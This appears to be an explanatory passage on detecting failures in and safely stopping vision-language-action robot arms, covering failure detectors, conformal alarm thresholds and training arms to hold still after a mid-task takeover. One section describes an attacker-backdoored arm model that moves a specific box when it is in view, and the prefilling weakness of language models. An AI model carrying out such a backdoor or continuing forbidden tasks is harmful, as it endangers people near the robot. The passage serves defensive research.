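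Finally, the braking robot's proof shows that it will stop before the obstacle, but not that it can stay there safely. A car could satisfy the same proof by stopping on a railway crossing. A walking robot's fallback has to keep it balanced until it sits, so a proof about braking distance leaves out most of the problem. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a less expected fallback, used by an unmanned cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center. The aircraft monitors the boundary of its permitted area and, if it crosses, ends the flight to keep away from populated areas. This is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the ground below is empty.

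Sometimes a barrier function has no safe action available. Wilkinson and colleagues note that avoiding a fast obstacle can require the arm to move faster than its joints allow. More often, the arm stays safe but makes no progress on its task. In some of their runs, the policy kept commanding a grasp that the filter blocked. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the filter sometimes pushed the arm higher than it had been in training, and the policy then behaved erratically and did not recover. A barrier function does not check for progress, so another part of the system has to detect that the task has failed and decide whether to stop the arm.

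## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models: when and how to stop

A robot must detect that a task has failed before it can stop the arm for that reason. How the arm stops also matters, because it may be holding something heavy, full or hot.

### Motions in chunks

From the camera images, the arm's position and an instruction such as "put the bottle on the rack", a vision-language-action model computes an action chunk, which is a short list of motions:

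$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

In OpenVLA-OFT, an openly released model, a chunk has $H = 8$ actions of seven numbers each. Six of the numbers specify how the gripper shifts and turns, and the seventh specifies whether it opens or closes. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model then computes the next chunk from new images.

Grouping actions into chunks makes the motion smoother and saves computing time, but the model gets no new images while the robot carries out a chunk. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of eight lasts 0.4 seconds. A stop therefore also has to cancel any actions still in the queue.

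These models learn mainly by imitation, from recordings that contain few examples of not starting a task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested models with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions. A run counted as a non-start if the arm touched nothing, completed no task and stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting point. Three models, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7, had no non-starts, and one of the GR00T versions completed a task in more than 60 per cent of its runs.

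Adding a prefix to the instruction did not keep the arms still. A separate gate that holds the arm when the instruction contains no task worked for five of six models. For the sixth, it let through 34 per cent of the runs with the instruction "xxx". Further training on examples that paired such instructions with no motion also worked, and afterwards no run with such an instruction completed a task. These models therefore need a stop that is either added separately or learned through training.

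### Scoring the risk of failure

According to *SAFE* (2025), vision-language-action models complete 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks they trained on but only 30 to 60 per cent of new ones. SAFE is a failure detector, a program that estimates during a run whether the task is going wrong. Its developers ran several models on many tasks and labelled each run only as a success or failure. During the runs they also recorded the model's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer before it turns them into motions.

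In some of the models, the features from failed runs gathered in the same region even when the tasks differed, which suggested that a single detector could work for many tasks. In one run, the features moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

In one version of SAFE, a small network $g$ turns the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a number. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

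$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training pushes the score $s_t$ up in failed runs and down in successful ones. Suppose each normal step adds 0.05 and each step after a missed grasp adds 0.6. After 20 normal steps the score is 1. If the arm then misses a grasp, the score reaches 4 five steps later, compared with 1.25 in a normal run.

The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step. A separate vision-language model that watches the camera images is far slower. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.3 seconds per step for one such monitor. The paper's own detector, which uses internal features as SAFE does, took a millisecond and was more accurate. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that simple probes of π0.5's internal activations match or beat monitors based on a separate model.

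SAFE trains its failure detector by treating every step of a failed run as a failure, although the robot may have done everything right until the last few seconds. Park and colleagues instead train on the most suspicious step of each run. In testing, LIBERO ends a run as soon as the task succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector could separate them perfectly from successful runs just by counting time. SAFE therefore compares scores at the same point in every run of a task.

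### Setting the alarm threshold

A risk score is useful only with a threshold above which the robot stops. SAFE sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives the threshold from successful runs. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use a version of the same method for their own detector and describe the steps:

1. Collect successful runs that the detector did not train on, and record the score at every step.
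2. Use some of these runs to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a measure $m_t$ of how much the scores vary there.
3. In each remaining run $i$, find the largest upward deviation, $R_i = \max_t\,(s_{i,t} - \mu_t)/m_t$.
4. Choose $q$ so that only a share $\alpha$ of these runs have a larger deviation, and set the threshold to $\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,m_t$.

Suppose step 3 has 19 runs, $\alpha$ is 10 per cent, and $q$ is the 18th smallest of the 19 deviations. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds $q$ only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent.

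The method uses the largest deviation in a run because an alarm at any moment stops the arm. If the threshold instead gave a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent moments, 64 per cent of successful runs would have at least one.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs but does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

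It also does not mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose an arm succeeds in 85 of 100 runs, $\alpha$ is 15 per cent, and the detector catches 12 of the 15 failures. About 13 successful runs also trigger an alarm, so roughly half of all alarms are false. This may be acceptable for an arm, since a false stop does less harm there than it does with a car in traffic.

The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the runs that set the threshold. A new task breaks this assumption, and a new lamp or a worn gripper could too. SAFE set the threshold on familiar tasks and then tested it on new ones. On three of five benchmarks, the detector raised more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows.

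The score itself also becomes less informative on new tasks, where the robot is most likely to fail. On a real arm with 13 tasks, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 87 per cent of the time on tasks the detector had trained on, and 64 per cent of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

### ReAP and ActFovea

ReAP raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. One network uses the current camera images to estimate how far the task has gone wrong. Another takes the same images and the chunk of actions that the model proposes, predicts the situation after those actions, and scores its risk. If a gripper is about to tip a mug, the second score can trigger the alarm while the mug is still upright.

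*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults in the data that passes between the robot and the model. It calculates from the arm's joints where the gripper should appear in the image and how the image should change as the arm moves. If the joints move but the image stays the same, the camera feed has probably frozen. For milder faults, such as a delayed image or a pattern covering part of it, ActFovea repairs the image or adjusts the motion, and the task continues. If the feed stays frozen, ActFovea stops the arm.

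The two studies measure different things. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| | ReAP | ActFovea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy of 77.0% with the model OpenVLA and 86.5% with π0 | Stopped the arm in all 2,000 runs with a frozen camera |
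| Warning time | On average 8.1% (OpenVLA) and 4.5% (π0) of the run before the failure began | No figure for warnings before a failure; the arm carried out 2 more actions after detection |
| False alarms | 21 of 75 successful runs (OpenVLA) and 3 of 90 (π0) | No figure; without faults, tasks succeeded as often as before |

A failed run in these tests lasts 535 steps, so ReAP's average warning with OpenVLA came about 43 steps early. That average excludes the failures ReAP missed, about 14 of 75. A language model used the recordings to estimate when each failure began.

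When a detector responds to either of two alarms, its false-alarm rate can reach $2\alpha$ even if each alarm meets its guaranteed limit of $\alpha$. Liu, Qing and colleagues set each of ReAP's two thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. Each alarm alone went off in 17 to 19 per cent of the successful runs with OpenVLA, and at least one went off in 28 per cent. Requiring both alarms would have cut the false alarms from 21 to 6, but ReAP would then have caught 41 failures instead of 62.

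ActFovea's results come from simulations with deliberate faults. A checker pattern over part of the images cut π0's success rate from 93.0 to 49.3 per cent, and ActFovea raised it to 90.3. When the camera froze, ActFovea stopped the arm, which would otherwise have carried out another 259 actions on average. A simpler safeguard paused the arm whenever the images were out of date. With a constant short delay, it kept pausing the arm and no task succeeded, although π0 alone still succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time.

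ReAP and ActFovea detect different problems, so ranking them would mean little. If the camera froze on a normal-looking scene, ReAP's image score would probably stay the same while the arm kept moving. ActFovea would probably miss a badly planned grasp, since the images, joints and actions would all be consistent with one another.

Park and colleagues' detector is easier to compare with ReAP. Its balanced accuracy was 83 to 85 per cent with OpenVLA and about 89 per cent with π0, which is better than ReAP's. But the two teams used different test runs and alarm levels, which greatly affect the scores. Both teams tested SAFE with OpenVLA on familiar tasks. It scored 82 per cent in Park and colleagues' study and 69 per cent in the other, partly because Liu, Qing and colleagues retrained it to raise alarms earlier, which made it less accurate.

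ReAP also ran on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its balanced accuracy was between 71 and 90 per cent. The system recorded alarms without stopping the robot, so the trial did not test what happens when an alarm stops an arm mid-task.

### Taking over halfway through a task

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known weakness of language models, which may refuse a harmful request but continue a harmful answer if someone supplies its opening words. A robot model that refuses to start a task might likewise finish it if the task is already under way.

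One experiment used 11 simulated LIBERO tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or turning on a stove. For each task, versions of OpenVLA-OFT were trained not to do it while the other tasks remained permitted. The original model then began the forbidden task, and a retrained version took over partway. The takeover came either early, ten steps after the command to close the gripper, or mid-task, halfway between that point and the end of the task.

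They compared their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), with six others:

- Gradient ascent makes the model worse at copying demonstrations of the forbidden task.
- Gradient difference does the same while the model rehearses the permitted tasks.
- NPO-RT treats the demonstrated actions as rejected answers, and also includes rehearsal.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal features when the input belongs to the forbidden task.
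- Refusal training teaches the arm to return to its home position.
- VLA-Forget changes the model one group of components at a time.

The table gives averages over the three groups of tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Forbidden task completed from the start | Forbidden task completed after takeover | Drops and falls after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
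| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
| RMU | 39.9 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 97.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4 | 30.9 | 20.3 | 72.9 |
| SAFI | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 94.6 |

Testing only from the start of a task would have made most of these methods look successful. NPO-RT, for example, almost never completed forbidden tasks from the start, but it completed nearly a third of them after a takeover.

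The averages don't show the even larger differences between tasks. The model with refusal training never turned on the stove in runs from the start, but it did so in 97.5 per cent of early takeovers and in every mid-task takeover. It never completed the bottle task after a takeover, but 65 per cent of the mid-task takeovers ended in a drop or fall, which a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed.

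Other methods left the task unfinished without stopping the arm. After gradient ascent, the motion commands reached the controller's limits in every run, and the held object ended up an average of 64 centimetres from where it had been.

The original model's 12.1 per cent may include objects on their way into a basket, because the test records a drop whenever an object is more than 10 centimetres lower than at takeover and touches neither the gripper nor its target. In the group of tasks with a basket, every drop recorded for the original model happened in a run that ended with the object touching the basket.

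### Training the model to hold still

SAFI needs no new recordings. It takes the demonstrations of the forbidden task and keeps the images and the instruction, but replaces the action chunk $A$ at every moment with a new one, $\bar A$. For action $k$ in the chunk and number $j$ in the action,

$$\bar A_{k,j} = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{for the six motion numbers} \\ A_{1,7} & \text{for the gripper} \end{cases}$$

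Here $h_j$ is the value for no motion, and $A_{1,7}$ is the gripper command at the start of the original chunk. A gripper that was closed around a bottle therefore stays closed.

The value for no motion is usually not zero, because the model outputs scaled numbers, where −1 and 1 stand for the low and high ends of the motions in the training data. If the motions in one direction range from −0.2 to 0.6, no motion corresponds to −0.5. A programmer who tried to stop the arm by setting the model's output to 0 would make it drift at 0.2, the middle of the range.

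The error between two chunks is the average difference between their numbers:

$$\ell(X,Y) = \frac{1}{56}\sum_{n=1}^{56}|x_n-y_n|$$

where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the 56 numbers in each chunk, seven for each of its eight actions. Training minimises the sum of two such errors, where $\hat A$ is the model's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}\,\ell(\hat A, \bar A)}_{\text{hold still}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}\,\ell(\hat A, A)}_{\text{rehearse}}$$

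The error weights all seven numbers equally, so a wrong gripper command, which can make the arm drop the bottle, adds no more to the total than an equally large mistake in one direction of motion. Training took about 12 minutes per forbidden task.

Liu, Wang and colleagues left out each part of the loss in turn on two of the three groups of tasks. Without rehearsal, the model almost never completed the forbidden task, but it also failed every permitted one. It could satisfy the rest of the loss by holding still whatever the instruction was. Without the hold examples, it completed the forbidden task in 99.7 and 100 per cent of takeovers on the two groups, like the original model.

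Another comparison shows why the other methods failed midway. When the hold examples came only from the part of the task before the gripper closed, the model did not start the task, but after a takeover it completed the task in 100 per cent of runs in one group and 98.7 per cent in the other. When the same number of examples was spread over the whole task, completion after a takeover fell to 0.6 per cent in both groups. Like the planners whose copying errors grow, the model behaves as intended only in situations covered in its training.

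### How steady the hold is

After a takeover, SAFI kept the held object within about 3 centimetres of its position on average, compared with 28 centimetres for the next best method. Nearly all of the remaining 1.3 per cent of completed tasks came from one task, in which the robot moves a bowl from between a plate and a small dish onto the plate. SAFI completed this task in 27.5 per cent of mid-task takeovers. When the researchers doubled the observation time to 440 actions, the completion rate rose to 37.5 per cent, and the share of runs in which the gripper was still touching the bowl fell from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent.

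A scripted hold, in which an ordinary program sends the command for no motion, was steadier than SAFI. It moved the object by 0.6 to 2.4 centimetres, compared with 1.5 to 4.8 for SAFI, and it never completed the bowl task. The script is therefore the better choice once a detector such as SAFE or a person with a stop button has triggered the stop.

A trained hold is useful when nothing outside the model detects that it should stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with a model that an attacker had altered to move a particular box, when it was in view, to a place the attacker had chosen. The instruction was ordinary and gave no warning. The altered model carried out the attack in 87.5 per cent of takeovers. After SAFI training it never did so, and it still completed 96 per cent of ordinary tasks when the box was absent. RMU also blocked every attack without a drop.

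All these results come from simulation, with one family of models and a single training run for each setting. There were no drops in roughly 800 takeovers, but the true rate under the same conditions could still be about 0.4 per cent. More importantly, the researchers used only tasks in which a scripted hold had already prevented both completion and accidents, and only takeovers that occurred while the gripper was touching the object. The study shows that a model can learn to hold where holding is safe, but does not test how a model could recognise that holding is dangerous.

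### A hot pan over a child

Suppose an arm is carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen when a child runs underneath it. Opening the gripper would be the worst response, because it would drop the pan on the child. Cutting the power could do the same, unless the gripper has springs that keep it shut. Holding still would be better, but the pan would remain above the child, so the arm would not have reached a safe state.

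The longer the arm holds the pan, the more likely it is to drop it. Suppose the grip has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each second. After a minute, the chance that the pan has fallen is almost 6 per cent. If moving the pan aside has a 1 per cent chance of spilling oil on the child, holding it is safer only if someone can get the child away within about ten seconds. These numbers are invented, but the bowl task shows that a learned hold can weaken with time.

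If the cameras, motors and software all work, the arm should keep its gripper closed and the pan level, move the pan slowly away from the child, and put it down out of reach. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could train responses such as putting an object down. SAFI's training method could use examples of such a movement instead of the hold. But the model would need many more examples, because a safe movement depends on where the child, the worktop and the arm are, while the command to hold is the same in every kitchen. Engineers would also find it harder to check the response with a script beforehand.

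A camera fault removes the information the arm needs for this movement, much as the Cruise car lacked the woman's true position when it pulled over. The arm could then hold the pan and sound an alarm, or retrace the path it had just taken. ActFovea can do a limited form of this retracing, since its safe stop may begin with one small reverse motion. The path behind the arm was clear a moment earlier, but the child may have moved into it since.

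It is safer to choose the route before the arm lifts the pan. If the arm keeps the pan low over the worktop and out of the child's reach, it can hold still at any point, and if the grip fails, the pan lands on the worktop.
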